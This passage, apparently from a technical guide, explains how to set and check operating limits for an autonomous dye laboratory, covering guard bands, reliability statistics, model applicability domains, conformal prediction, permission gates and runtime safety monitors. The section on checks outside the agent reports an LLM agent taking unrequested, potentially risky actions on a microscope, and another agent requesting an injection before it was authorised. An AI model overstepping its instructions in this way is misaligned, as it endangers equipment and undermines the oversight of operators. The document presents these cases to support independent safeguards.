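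| 0.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 5% | 37% |
| 0.6 °C | 1.4 °C | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 0.1% | 84% |

A better thermometer reduces both risks. If the staff halve the uncertainty to 0.15 °C, the guard band for a 5% risk is 0.25 °C, and the chance of holding back the same good run falls from 37% to about 1%. A heater that keeps the liquid closer to the set point also helps, because few runs then come near the limit.

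A guard band can also lie outside the true limit, when someone wants strong evidence of a breach before acting. In OIML's example, police with a radar accurate to 2% need a reading of 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. The dye laboratory can use both kinds of guard band to separate the three possible results of its check. A reading within 1.5 °C of the set point is a pass, one more than 2.5 °C away is a fail, and anything between, such as the 61.9 °C reading, is unknown.

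Another rule, used for verifying measuring instruments, has no guard band but requires the expanded uncertainty (2u) to be at most a third of the permitted error. The dye laboratory's thermometer would meet an equivalent requirement, since its expanded uncertainty of 0.6 °C is less than a third of 2.0 °C, and the 61.9 °C reading would then pass. The envelope therefore has to include the decision rule as well as the limit.

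### What 59 successes can support

So far the staff have tested the parts of the method. To test the whole envelope, they can do a series of runs inside it and count the failures. They need to define failure in advance and detect it independently of the software they are testing. Here a run fails if the yield measured by chromatography differs from the reported yield by more than 5 points.

Suppose each run succeeds with probability R, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. If R were 0.95, the chance of 59 successes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and it would be smaller still for any lower R. So 59 runs without a failure support a reliability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For a reliability R and a confidence C, the number of runs is

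n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Under the success run theorem, showing 90% reliability at 90% confidence takes 22 runs without a failure (Jose, 2023). Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 such runs.

The staff have to set the number of runs beforehand. If run 40 fails, they can't ignore it and carry on to 59 successes. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs to support the same claim. If they repair the cause of the failure, they have changed the system and have to restart the count.

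The runs must also be independent and must resemble those the claim is about. Schenkelberg (2015) describes a supplier that tests 22 items under the stresses of shipping. A test on a shelf would not show how the items handle shipping. Fifty-nine dye runs that share one afternoon, one calibration and one bottle of each reagent sample each of those conditions only once. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* addresses this in its statistical plan by resampling whole experimental batches when their runs share conditions.

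Even a representative sample of runs can only establish average reliability over the envelope. Suppose runs always fail in one corner that makes up 2% of the envelope and succeed everywhere else. The chance that 59 random runs all miss that corner is 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. Overall reliability is 98%, but if an optimiser settles in that corner, every run there will fail.

### Why an optimiser's runs are a poor sample

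The first 59 successes of an autonomous campaign may be poor evidence of reliability across all operating conditions, because an optimiser chooses runs that look promising or informative, and most of these may come from a small part of the envelope. If only six of the 59 had set points below 50 °C, those six demonstrate a reliability of only 61% in that range at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/6)).

The same runs can give a misleading estimate of how much a factor matters. The yield curve is almost flat near the best temperature, so an optimiser that spends most of its runs there will collect data in which a 2 °C error hardly changes the yield. A temperature limit based on that data could be far too loose at 60 °C, where the yield changes by 0.5 points per degree.

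Sloman, Oppenheimer and Broomell (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied experiments chosen to be as informative as possible about a model. If the model had the wrong form, unrepresentative choices could bias the estimates, and the bias grew with the model's error. The bias was smaller for models that allowed for more random noise. Their evidence comes from an analysis of linear models and a simulated experiment on people's preferences, so the size of the bias in a chemistry laboratory is an open question.

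Adaptive choice is still useful for finding a limit. As *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (2019) explains, adaptive methods can add test points near the estimated boundary between success and failure, where they are most informative. The staff could use one to find where samples turn cloudy, then confirm the resulting envelope with runs the optimiser didn't choose. Those runs can be random or follow a Latin hypercube, which divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice.

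A laboratory may already have some suitable runs from benchmarking its optimiser. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes comparing an optimiser's speed with that of a reference strategy, such as choosing settings uniformly at random. If staff run that comparison on the real equipment, the random runs can also count as evidence for the envelope, provided that someone checks their yields independently.

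### Common faults in setting limits

Some laboratories copy a limit from an instrument's data sheet, but that limit may not hold for their own samples. The dye laboratory's data sheet might give a range up to an absorbance of 3.0, for example, but with 0.2% stray light, a sample at that limit would read about 16% low.

A certificate may also omit the information staff need to calculate a guard band. *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a certificate stating only that a result conforms to a tolerance of ±2.0, from which nobody can work out an uncertainty or a risk. If the certificate adds that the acceptance limits were ±1.5 and the probability of conformity was at least 97%, the reader can calculate a standard uncertainty of 0.5/1.88, or about 0.27. A laboratory that has only the statement of conformity should ask the supplier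 for the uncertainty.

Another mistake is to test factors one at a time. With four factors, this takes one baseline run and four others that each change a single factor, so no run combines two changes. If the baseline is a short wait in a warm room, the staff will never see a vial wait ten minutes in the cold. ACS GCIPR's *Comparing Traditional Approaches to Experimental Design* lists the failure to identify interactions among the method's disadvantages, along with limited coverage and inefficient use of resources. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote a 1947 defense of the method by Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage, who pointed out deficiencies of factorial designs for finding a maximum. Setting limits, however, requires finding the bad combinations that a search for a maximum can ignore.

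Testing only the corners assumes that the response follows a straight line between them. If the yield peaked at the set point and fell equally on both sides, the runs at −2 °C and +2 °C would agree, and temperature would seem not to matter. Shari (2018), in *Energize Two-Level Factorials*, recommends adding runs at the centre to detect such a curve.

The opposite mistake, testing a range only at its centre, is more dangerous in a closed loop because optimisers tend to choose points near the edges. Measurement error is also often larger there. A fixed error in the fraction of light that passes through a sample causes an absorbance error proportional to 10ᴬ, which is five times as large at an absorbance of 1.50 as at 0.80. If the staff measured the scatter only at 0.80, their guard band at 1.50 would be a fifth of the required width.

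## Finding where the analysis software stops being reliable

A run can meet every physical condition in its envelope and still give a wrong result, because the software that interprets the measurements has its own limits. An input may be unlike any in the software's training data, or the true explanation may be missing from its options, so it picks the best of several wrong ones. The A-Lab's analysis had the second problem with disordered compounds, because its database listed only ordered structures.

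Suppose the dye laboratory's staff replace their conversion formula with a learned model that estimates yield from absorbance at three wavelengths. The dye absorbs strongly at the first wavelength, half as strongly at the second and not at all at the third, so a reading at the third would suggest cloudiness. The staff train the model on 60 runs whose yields they also measured by chromatography. All 60 samples were clear and free of coloured by-products. If a later sample contains such a by-product, its temperature, reagents and main absorbance can all be within their limits, and the model will return a yield that looks normal.

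### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which someone has shown its predictions to be reliable. Chemists have long used applicability domains for QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models, which predict how a molecule behaves from numbers that describe its structure. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library, offers 11 ways to define the boundary. The simplest is a box around the training data. Like separate limits on temperature and absorbance, the box can permit bad combinations of values.

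A common alternative is leverage, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is a column containing a 1 and the sample's three readings, and X is a table with one such row for each training run. If the model has p parameters and n training runs, the leverages of those runs average p/n. The usual warning limit is three times the average:

h* = 3p/n

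The dye model has four parameters, a constant and one coefficient for each wavelength, so its limit is 3 × 4/60 = 0.20.

Published papers define p in two ways. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* counts the inputs plus one, as above. *Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway* counts only the inputs and writes the limit as 3(p + 1)/n. Both methods give 0.20 for the dye model, but using one paper's p in the other's formula gives 0.15 or 0.25.

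Leverage can detect an odd combination of ordinary readings. It equals (1 + d²)/n, where n is the number of training samples and d is the Mahalanobis distance, a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations between the inputs. In the training data, the readings at the first two wavelengths rise and fall together because the dye causes both. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and the third reading is average. A sample one standard deviation above average at both wavelengths has a leverage of 0.03. If a by-product shifts the second reading to one standard deviation below average while the first stays one above, the leverage is 0.35, well outside the domain.

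The leverage rule doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions need to be. With four parameters, it always puts the boundary 3.3 standard deviations from the centre, however many runs the staff add. It can also fail to detect a gap in the middle of the data. If 30 of the training samples were very pale and 30 very dark, leverage would be lowest for medium samples, even though nobody had tested any.

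Measuring the distance to the nearest training samples would reveal that gap. The staff could average the distances to the five nearest and compare the result with the same figure for the training runs. Density methods are similar but estimate how crowded the training data are around the new input. One version in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) places the new input among M training points, finds its k nearest neighbours and calculates (k − 1)/(MV), where V is the volume that holds them.

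Distance from the training data becomes a useful limit once someone has compared it with the size of the model's errors. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) made this comparison for a model that predicts the energy needed to remove an electron from a material's surface. Predictions farther from the training data had larger errors and less reliable error bars. The dye laboratory's staff allow 3 percentage points for errors in the absorbance reading. They could send samples at various distances for chromatography and set the limit where the model's errors begin to exceed that allowance.

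### A test of 15 detectors

Distance checks are harder to apply to a neural network because it converts each input into its own list of numbers, called an embedding. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 methods for detecting unusual embeddings in networks that predict material properties. They left one group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, out of the training data and checked whether each method could distinguish it from familiar materials.

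The score is the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar material as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method averaged 0.531 over 264 combinations of network, property and left-out group.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on embeddings labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. In some combinations the classifiers succeeded, so the embeddings contained the information and the detectors had failed to use it. In others the classifiers also failed, which suggests that the network had discarded the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The network would then have to change, because a better detector can't recover information that the embeddings lack.

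Predictions for unfamiliar materials also aren't always unreliable. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network predicted the left-out materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. Where its errors did grow, the distance and density methods worked better when the increase was larger. Even so, when the researchers used the detectors to decide which predictions to reject, the best detector closed only 37% of the gap between rejecting at random and rejecting the worst predictions first.

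The dye model is an easier case because its three inputs have known physical meanings. A laboratory that relies on a neural network should leave groups of its own samples out of training and test its detector on them before listing the detector as a check in its envelope.

### Conformal prediction

A domain check accepts or rejects an input, whereas conformal prediction puts an interval around each estimate. The dye laboratory's staff could make 39 more runs at randomly chosen settings and compare the model's estimated yields with those measured by chromatography. They would then sort the 39 errors by size and take the 36th smallest. If that error were 4 percentage points, they would report an estimate of 70% as 66 to 74%.

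With n calibration runs and an accepted error rate α, they take the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the rank is 40 × 0.9 = 36. If the next run comes from the same process as the 39, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 40 errors. The chance that it is one of the 36 smallest, and so within the interval, is 36/40, or 90%.

This argument holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally probable. The 90% coverage is also an average over all runs, so the intervals can reach it even if they always miss the true value in one small region of the envelope.

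A closed loop breaks exchangeability because earlier results determine the next input, even though the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. In the dye laboratory, the optimiser moves towards recipes with high reported yields. Some of those yields are high only because the model overestimated them, so the errors near the recipes the optimiser selects may well be larger than in the 39 random runs.

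### How far the intervals can miss

A model's prediction intervals can become unreliable on new kinds of input. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested this with models that predict the size of droplets made in tiny channels. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 91.0% in data from the same source as the training data, but only 55.1% in data from other publications. The average error rose from 5.3% to 11.0%.

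Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, isolated the effect of the calibration data by keeping the model and test molecules the same. All the test molecules had ring frameworks that were absent from the training data. The model predicted lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. When calibrated on familiar frameworks, its 90% intervals contained 84.1% of the true values. When calibrated on other new frameworks, they contained 90.4% and were about 15% wider. For a second property, whether a molecule can enter the brain from the blood, coverage stayed above 90% with either calibration set, so unfamiliar inputs don't always cause a shortfall.

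A laboratory can therefore restore coverage by calibrating on runs like those it will use, but this requires measured outcomes from the new region. The dye laboratory could send a random share of the optimiser's recent samples for chromatography and recalculate the interval from the results. The guarantee would still be approximate, because the optimiser keeps moving to new regions.

Statisticians have also developed corrections that need no new measurements. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration error by how much more likely its input is to occur during use than during calibration. If the optimiser chose settings above 70 °C three times as often as the calibration plan did, errors from that range would count three times as much. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting to algorithms that select their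 own data. But if no calibration run went above 70 °C, there are no errors from that range to weight.

Equipment can also drift in ways nobody can describe in advance. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving more weight to recent data, which reduces the loss of coverage but may not remove it.

Srivastava and Kassetty found that the width of a prediction interval was related more to how much lipophilicity varied among similar training molecules than to how unfamiliar the input was. A laboratory that wants to detect unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a separate check. They also tried discarding the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals before picking the 124 most promising, and the share of picks that were hits fell from 61.5% to 59.1%. The conformal step couldn't have improved this filter, because it widened every interval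 by the same amount and so didn't change which molecules were discarded.

Zhang found that no statistic calculated without measuring the new samples could certify individual candidates. Measuring some of the samples helped more. After up to 20 measurements, an updated model's error was at most 1.25 times its original level in 90% of tests on data from a new laboratory, but in only 40% of those on data from a new device. The tests used published data, with no new experiments.

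### When no available explanation is right

Software that compares explanations will always find a best one, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the dye laboratory's software can explain the three readings only as a clear sample or a cloudy one. A clear sample gives readings in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0, and cloudiness adds the same amount at every wavelength. A sample with a coloured by-product reads 0.80, 0.90 and 0.00, which fits neither explanation.

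The closest match for a clear sample is 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00. For a cloudy one it is about 0.97, 0.57 and 0.17. Dividing the square root of the summed squared differences by the square root of the summed squared readings gives a misfit of 37% for the clear sample and 34% for the cloudy one. Software that only ranks the two fits will report a cloudy sample. To reject both, it needs a limit on how poor the best fit may be.

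Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, built such a limit into a program called CARTOGRAPH. It works with a library of candidate models and makes three kinds of decision:

- Select: run the experiment that would reveal most about the points on which the models still disagree. If two coefficients are in dispute and every experiment so far has measured only their sum, the next one should respond to their difference.
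- Resolve: treat the question as settled once the experiments have determined every disputed coefficient.
- Refuse: withhold or withdraw an answer if even the best model fits too poorly.

Resolving a question shows only which model in the library is best, so the program needs the refusal step as well. It calculates the residual ratio

ρ = min_ℓ ‖y − f_ℓ‖ / ‖φ(y)‖

where y is the measured data, f_ℓ is the best fit of model ℓ, and φ(y) is a list of summary features such as the peak value. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If ρ exceeds a threshold δ, the program refuses to identify a model. Otherwise it names the best model, provided that this model leads the runner-up by a set margin.

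In a simulated system with eight mechanisms, the selection step found the best next experiment in 65% of 144 trials. A simpler rule, which picks the experiment on which the models disagree most, found it in 2%. Expected information gain, an established criterion, found it in 63%. The selection step is therefore only a small improvement on existing methods, and the refusal step is more unusual.

### Three answers given and withdrawn

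Shah and Kartik tested refusal on simulated pharmacokinetics (how the amount of a drug in the body changes over time). The library held three models of a drug taken by mouth: one that treats the body as a single compartment, one that adds a delay before absorption, and one with two compartments. They then simulated three drugs that no model in the library could represent and, as a control, a slightly altered version of a library model.

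For each of the three drugs, the program identified a library model at the start or after one round of experiments, but it withdrew all three answers over rounds two to five as ρ rose above the threshold of 0.25. It identified the control at the start and kept that answer throughout. The table gives the final values of ρ and the result at other thresholds.

| Simulated case | Final ρ | δ = 0.20 or 0.25 | δ = 0.30 | δ = 0.35 |
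|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's rate of removing the drug changes over time | 0.340 | Refused | Refused | Wrongly identified |
| Removal has a maximum rate | 0.260 | Refused | Wrongly identified | Wrongly identified |
| The drug returns to the gut from the liver | 0.325 | Refused | Refused | Wrongly identified |
| Control | 0.134 | Correctly identified | Correctly identified | Correctly identified |

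The early mistakes are unsurprising because several models can fit the same few measurements. An autonomous laboratory should therefore keep testing each identification after making it.

The threshold leaves little room for error. The misfit for the drug with a maximum removal rate ended only 0.01 above the threshold of 0.25, and a threshold of 0.30 would not have flagged it. The researchers set the threshold near the 95th percentile of misfits from cases that the library could represent. Another laboratory would have to repeat that calibration with its own models and noise.

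They also tried a common measure of uncertainty, the spread of the best model's predictions. It stayed below 0.25 in all four cases and so missed all three drugs, because a wrong model can make very consistent predictions. The comparison used the same cutoff for both measures, so a cutoff chosen for the spread might have done better.

A residual check can't detect a wrong explanation that fits well. If the dye laboratory's by-product had the same spectrum as the dye, the clear-sample explanation would match the readings perfectly, so ρ would be zero.

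Poor fits may be normal with real data. Shah and Kartik also took 96 sets of measurements from a US Environmental Protection Agency database of chemicals in the body. For 88 of them, at least one of the three models could not be fitted, and the analysis used only the other eight.

### Auditing the A-Lab's claims

The A-Lab's correction gave Shah and Kartik a set of real claims with later verdicts. They took the 40 claims of success and asked whether a residual rule would have separated the 36 that manual re-analysis confirmed from the four it found inconclusive. For this they used a different ratio:

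ρ = √( (R_wp/20)² + ((100 − w_target)/100)² + (w_alt/100)² )

R_wp is the misfit of the X-ray pattern in percent, w_target is the target's share of the sample, and w_alt is the share of the largest other compound. The threshold is 0.776, the 95th percentile among claims that the A-Lab labelled full successes and the re-analysis confirmed.

The rule flagged all four inconclusive claims and passed 32 of the 36 confirmed ones. The fit residual alone, with a threshold set the same way, flagged none of the inconclusive claims and two of the confirmed ones. This supports Leeman and colleagues' objection that a single fit score can't establish what a sample contains.

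The rule's power seems to come mostly from the target's share of the sample. With an R_wp of 8%, a sample that is 90% target and 10% another compound scores 0.42 and passes. One that is 40% target and 60% another compound scores 0.94, and would still score 0.85 with a perfect fit. A rule that used only the target's share gave the same counts as the full rule, flagging four of four and four of 36. The full rule also records the fit for anyone who reviews the decision.

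Four inconclusive claims are too few to show how well the rule would work elsewhere. The rule caught all four, but at 95% confidence its true catch rate could be as low as 47% (0.05^(1/4)). The researchers also calibrated the threshold on confirmed claims that they then included in the test, so the high pass rate is partly a result of the calibration. When they recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the calibration claims, it ranged from about 0.50 to 1.09.

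The R_wp values came from the later manual refinements, so the audit doesn't show what the A-Lab's own software could have flagged during the campaign. It also leaves out the main dispute about the A-Lab, because the researchers did not count a claim as inconclusive if the only doubt was whether the crystal was ordered. They present the result as an example of an auditable log and do not claim to settle what the samples contained.

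### Draft European rules for medicines factories

Drug manufacturers face the same problem when a model helps decide whether to accept a product. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) have drafted an annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules. The annex would not apply to a research laboratory, but its requirements are a useful guide to what a model's operating envelope should include.

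Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a company should describe the full range of inputs it intends the model to handle (the "input sample space"), including rare variations. Where relevant, the company should divide this range into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect, and have enough test data in each to measure performance with confidence. Once the model is in use, the company should regularly check that the inputs are still within the range.

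A subgroup missing from the training data can be hard to notice. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. It was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, but a client also used it at a packaging site. The tool looked for familiar words such as "sterile", and when it found none, it rated the problem low or medium. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. They discovered the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

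The draft also recommends logging the model's confidence in each output, where applicable. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a prediction, much like the "unknown" result in the dye laboratory's checks. But confidence alone would be a weak trigger, since a model can assign high confidence to a new kind of input or a wrong explanation. The dye laboratory could also return "unknown" when the leverage exceeds 0.20 or the best fit is too poor.

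For critical uses, the draft permits only static models, which don't learn during use, and requires them to always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models. The dye laboratory could meet the first condition by keeping its yield model unchanged throughout the campaign while the optimiser, which only proposes recipes, continues to learn.

These exclusions may change. The draft received about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in June and July 2026 on whether safeguards could make adaptive and generative models acceptable, according to its *Good manufacturing practice*. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the agency's work plan has the final text going to the Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's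 *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication.

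## Checking the conditions while experiments run

Now that the dye laboratory's envelope has limits and guard bands, software can check individual runs against them. Suppose the optimiser proposes run 212, a new recipe with a set point of 60 °C. The software can check some conditions before the robot moves, but others only while the liquid is hot or after the instrument has measured the sample.

### Before the robot moves

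A correctly written command can still be wrong for the device that receives it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes giving each device a machine-readable description of the commands it accepts. In its example, a heater accepts a target temperature from 4 to 150 °C and a holding time in seconds. Before sending a command, software checks the units and the range, whether another job has reserved the device, and whether the necessary earlier steps have finished. A set point of 100 °C would be within that heater's range but outside the dye laboratory's envelope, so the software has to check the command against both.

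The checks for run 212 might look like this:

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | 60 °C with the declared range of 40 to 80 °C | Pass |
| Volumes | The total with the size of the vial; every volume with zero | Pass |
| Stock | The 4.0 mL of reagent B in the recipe with the 3.7 mL that the pipette can reach | Fail |
| Reagent age | The age of each reagent when the robot will dispense it, at most 13 days, with the limit of 14 | Pass |
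| Calibration | The date the thermometer's calibration expires with the time the run will end | Pass |
| Permission | The settings in the request with those the optimiser may change | Pass |

The volume check would have caught the recipes in the Ginkgo project that called for a negative amount of water. The stock check is less reliable because the software usually calculates the remaining amount by subtracting each dispensed volume from the starting amount. If the pipette delivers slightly more than commanded, the error grows with every run, so the staff should weigh the bottle now and then. When someone replaces reagent B, the software has to repeat the checks because the new bottle has its own age and batch.

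### Checks outside the agent

If a language-model agent writes the commands, the permission check belongs in software that the agent can't change or skip. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested AILA, a system in which such agents operate an atomic force microscope. This instrument scans a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. The agents had to carry out 100 tasks on a real microscope.

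The journal version, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, counts three attempts at each task. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 29% of the 300 attempts went wrong. Faulty code was the main cause, but in 5.7% of attempts the agent did not follow its instructions. In one case, the researchers had told it only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. The researchers call this "sleepwalking". The final answer was sometimes still correct, so checking only the results would have missed the extra actions.

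The models in that study date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often current models err. But an agent that oversteps in one command out of a thousand would still do so several times in a campaign of a few thousand commands.

The researchers withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, to protect the microscope. Withholding it makes a dangerous command harder for a model to find, but the command may already be in the model's training data. A permission check in the instrument's control program blocks the command either way.

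In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose which samples to inject into an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass. People had prepared the samples in a 28-well plate, with 24 wells for different ways of making an azo dye and four for controls. Before the campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then needed no approval for individual injections.

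Several programs checked each request in turn. One on the laboratory's server compared it with the approved limits and checked that nobody had triggered the emergency stop. Another confirmed that the sample existed. A third, on the instrument's own computer, checked that the method was on an approved list, that the instrument was free and that the queue had room. The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. Six of these were duplicates, and one was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission. At one point the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

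Most of the refusals prevented wasted or conflicting jobs, so they are weak evidence of how the checks would handle a harmful request. The checks don't assess chemical hazards, and nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. The approval step could also be bypassed. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, which meant raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record. A laboratory therefore has to protect the file that holds the limits as carefully as the instrument, and give staff a proper way to change it.

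Liu and colleagues also tested whether the agent could search well within its limits. They replayed the data from the finished plate, showing the agent a well's result only after it chose that well. The agent typically measured the best condition at about the seventh injection. Choosing among the 28 wells at random would take 14.5 injections on average. Every campaign that allowed eight or more injections identified the best condition.

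The researchers tested one model, Claude Opus 5, on one plate, with at most three campaigns for each injection limit, and did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation. The limit also affected the search. In the one campaign that allowed all 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection.

### The margin during a run

Once the heater is on, the software has to judge a whole series of readings. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on measurements over time. Its main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each with a time window. The dye laboratory's temperature condition becomes

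φ = □[a,b] ( |T(t) − T_set| ≤ 1.5 °C )

Here T(t) is the reading at time t, a is when the warm-up ends, and b is when the heater switches off. The limit is 1.5 °C rather than 2.0 °C because the formula applies to readings, which require the guard band.

STL also provides a margin, which researchers call robustness (a different meaning from robustness in method validation). For an "always" condition, the margin is the smallest distance to the limit at any time in the window:

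ρ = min over t in [a,b] of ( 1.5 °C − |T(t) − T_set| )

If the reading farthest from the set point in run 212 is a peak of 61.2 °C, the margin is 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3 °C. If the peak is 61.8 °C, the margin is −0.3 °C, which is a departure even though 61.8 °C is within the true limit of 62.0 °C. The reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C, so there is about a 25% chance that the liquid was above 62.0 °C. The check therefore returns "unknown", and the software holds back the yield.

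A positive margin means the readings satisfy the formula, and a negative margin means they violate it, according to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a margin of exactly zero as inconclusive. The 2019 theorem covers only the readings, so if the thermometer shows 60 °C when the liquid is actually at 64 °C, the margin is still +1.5 °C, the best possible value.

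For an "eventually" condition, the margin is the largest value in the window, because one good moment is enough. Combining the two operators gives the staff a definition of the warm-up, which they had left vague:

◇[0,15 min] □[0,2 min] ( |T(t) − T_set| ≤ 1.5 °C )

A two-minute period in which every reading is within the limit must begin within the first 15 minutes. The warm-up ends when the first such period ends. If there is none, the run has failed to warm up properly, and the software can stop it.

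Software can calculate the margin during the run. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a library for this purpose and credits Fainekos and Pappas with first adding such margins to temporal logic. As new readings arrive, the margin of an "always" condition can fall but never rise. If it turns negative five minutes into the heating, the run has violated the condition regardless of later readings, and the laboratory can decide at once whether to finish it. A positive margin could still turn negative until the heater switches off.

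The margin depends only on the worst reading. Ten seconds at 61.8 °C and forty minutes at 61.8 °C both give −0.3 °C, so the software should also record how long a breach lasted. It should allow for temperature changes between readings too, which it can do by subtracting the largest rise the readings could have missed from the margin. If the liquid can warm or cool by at most 1.0 °C a minute and the thermometer takes a reading every ten seconds, the temperature can rise up to 0.08 °C above the higher of two neighbouring readings, or 0.17 °C if one reading is missing.

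### A gate that runs throughout

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, published in October 2026, proposes using STL margins to protect people and equipment during a run. The gate watches the temperature T, the robot's contact force F and its distance d from glassware. These have different units, so the software divides each margin by a fixed scale s and takes the smallest:

m = min { (T_crit − T)/s_T , (F_max − F)/s_F , (d − d_safe)/s_d }

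Suppose the dye laboratory's robot grips a vial with a force of 4.6 newtons, and the limit and the scale are both 5.0 newtons. The margin for force is (5.0 − 4.6) / 5.0 = 0.08. If the gate requires at least 0.10, it blocks the next action, even if the margins for temperature and distance are large. The staff have to choose the scales carefully, because a larger scale gives a smaller margin for the same gap between a measurement and its limit.

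The gate also blocks actions if a safety reading is invalid or out of date, or if it stops receiving the heartbeat, a regular signal that shows a device or program is still running. It works independently of the AI model that proposes the actions, and it stays on during long waits, when the model may be idle. The basic control software exists, but the safety tests on hardware have not been done yet. Nobody yet knows how many faults the gate would catch, or how often it would stop a good run.

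### Faulty and stale readings

A thermometer stuck at 60.0 °C will keep reading within limits even if the real temperature moves outside them, so the software has to check that the readings are reliable before using them.

A stale reading is one that was correct once but is now too old. To catch it, the software needs to record when the sensor took the reading, because a message can arrive late or a program can keep resending the last value. If the software fills a gap with an estimate, it should label it as one. Otherwise a temperature log can look complete even though the thermometer was disconnected for ten minutes.

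A stuck sensor may keep sending readings with new timestamps but the same value. If the dye laboratory's thermometer normally flickers by a few hundredths of a degree, thirty identical readings in a row are suspicious. A jump from 60 to 75 °C within ten seconds also suggests a fault, because the heater can't raise the temperature that fast. The software can also compare the thermometer's readings with the heater's power. If the heater has been at full power for five minutes and the reading hasn't changed, either the heater or the thermometer has failed.

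These checks can't catch a thermometer that drifts slowly, because its readings look normal.

### Limiting a command before it causes a breach

A monitor can detect a breach only once it has begun, but a control barrier function lets software prevent one by restricting commands more tightly as the system approaches a limit. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for autonomous laboratories, places this function in the layer closest to the hardware, where it still works if the planning software makes a mistake.

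The method needs a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. Suppose the dye laboratory's solvent becomes dangerous at 85 °C. Then h = 85 − T, and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate that falls as h gets smaller. If the system starts inside the safe region and always obeys this condition, it never crosses the boundary. With γ = 0.2 per minute, the liquid may warm by up to 3 °C a minute at 70 °C, 1 °C a minute at 80 °C and 0.2 °C a minute at 84 °C.

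The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If the AI system requests the command u_AI, the filter sends

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero, such as γh. If the software sets a heating rate of 3 °C a minute when the liquid is at 80 °C, the filter reduces it to 1 °C a minute. At 65 °C, it allows the full 3 °C a minute. A laboratory with several limits gives each one its own condition.

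This guarantee depends on accurate readings and an accurate model of how the liquid responds. If the thermometer reads 4 °C low, the filter would let the liquid approach 89 °C. The filter also needs a command available that can keep the system safe. It can turn the heater off but can't cool the liquid, so it can't keep the liquid within the limit if the reaction gives off heat too quickly.

A correction can also change the experiment. If the filter slows the heating in run 212, the run may be safe, but its yield will come from a slower warm-up than the recipe specified.

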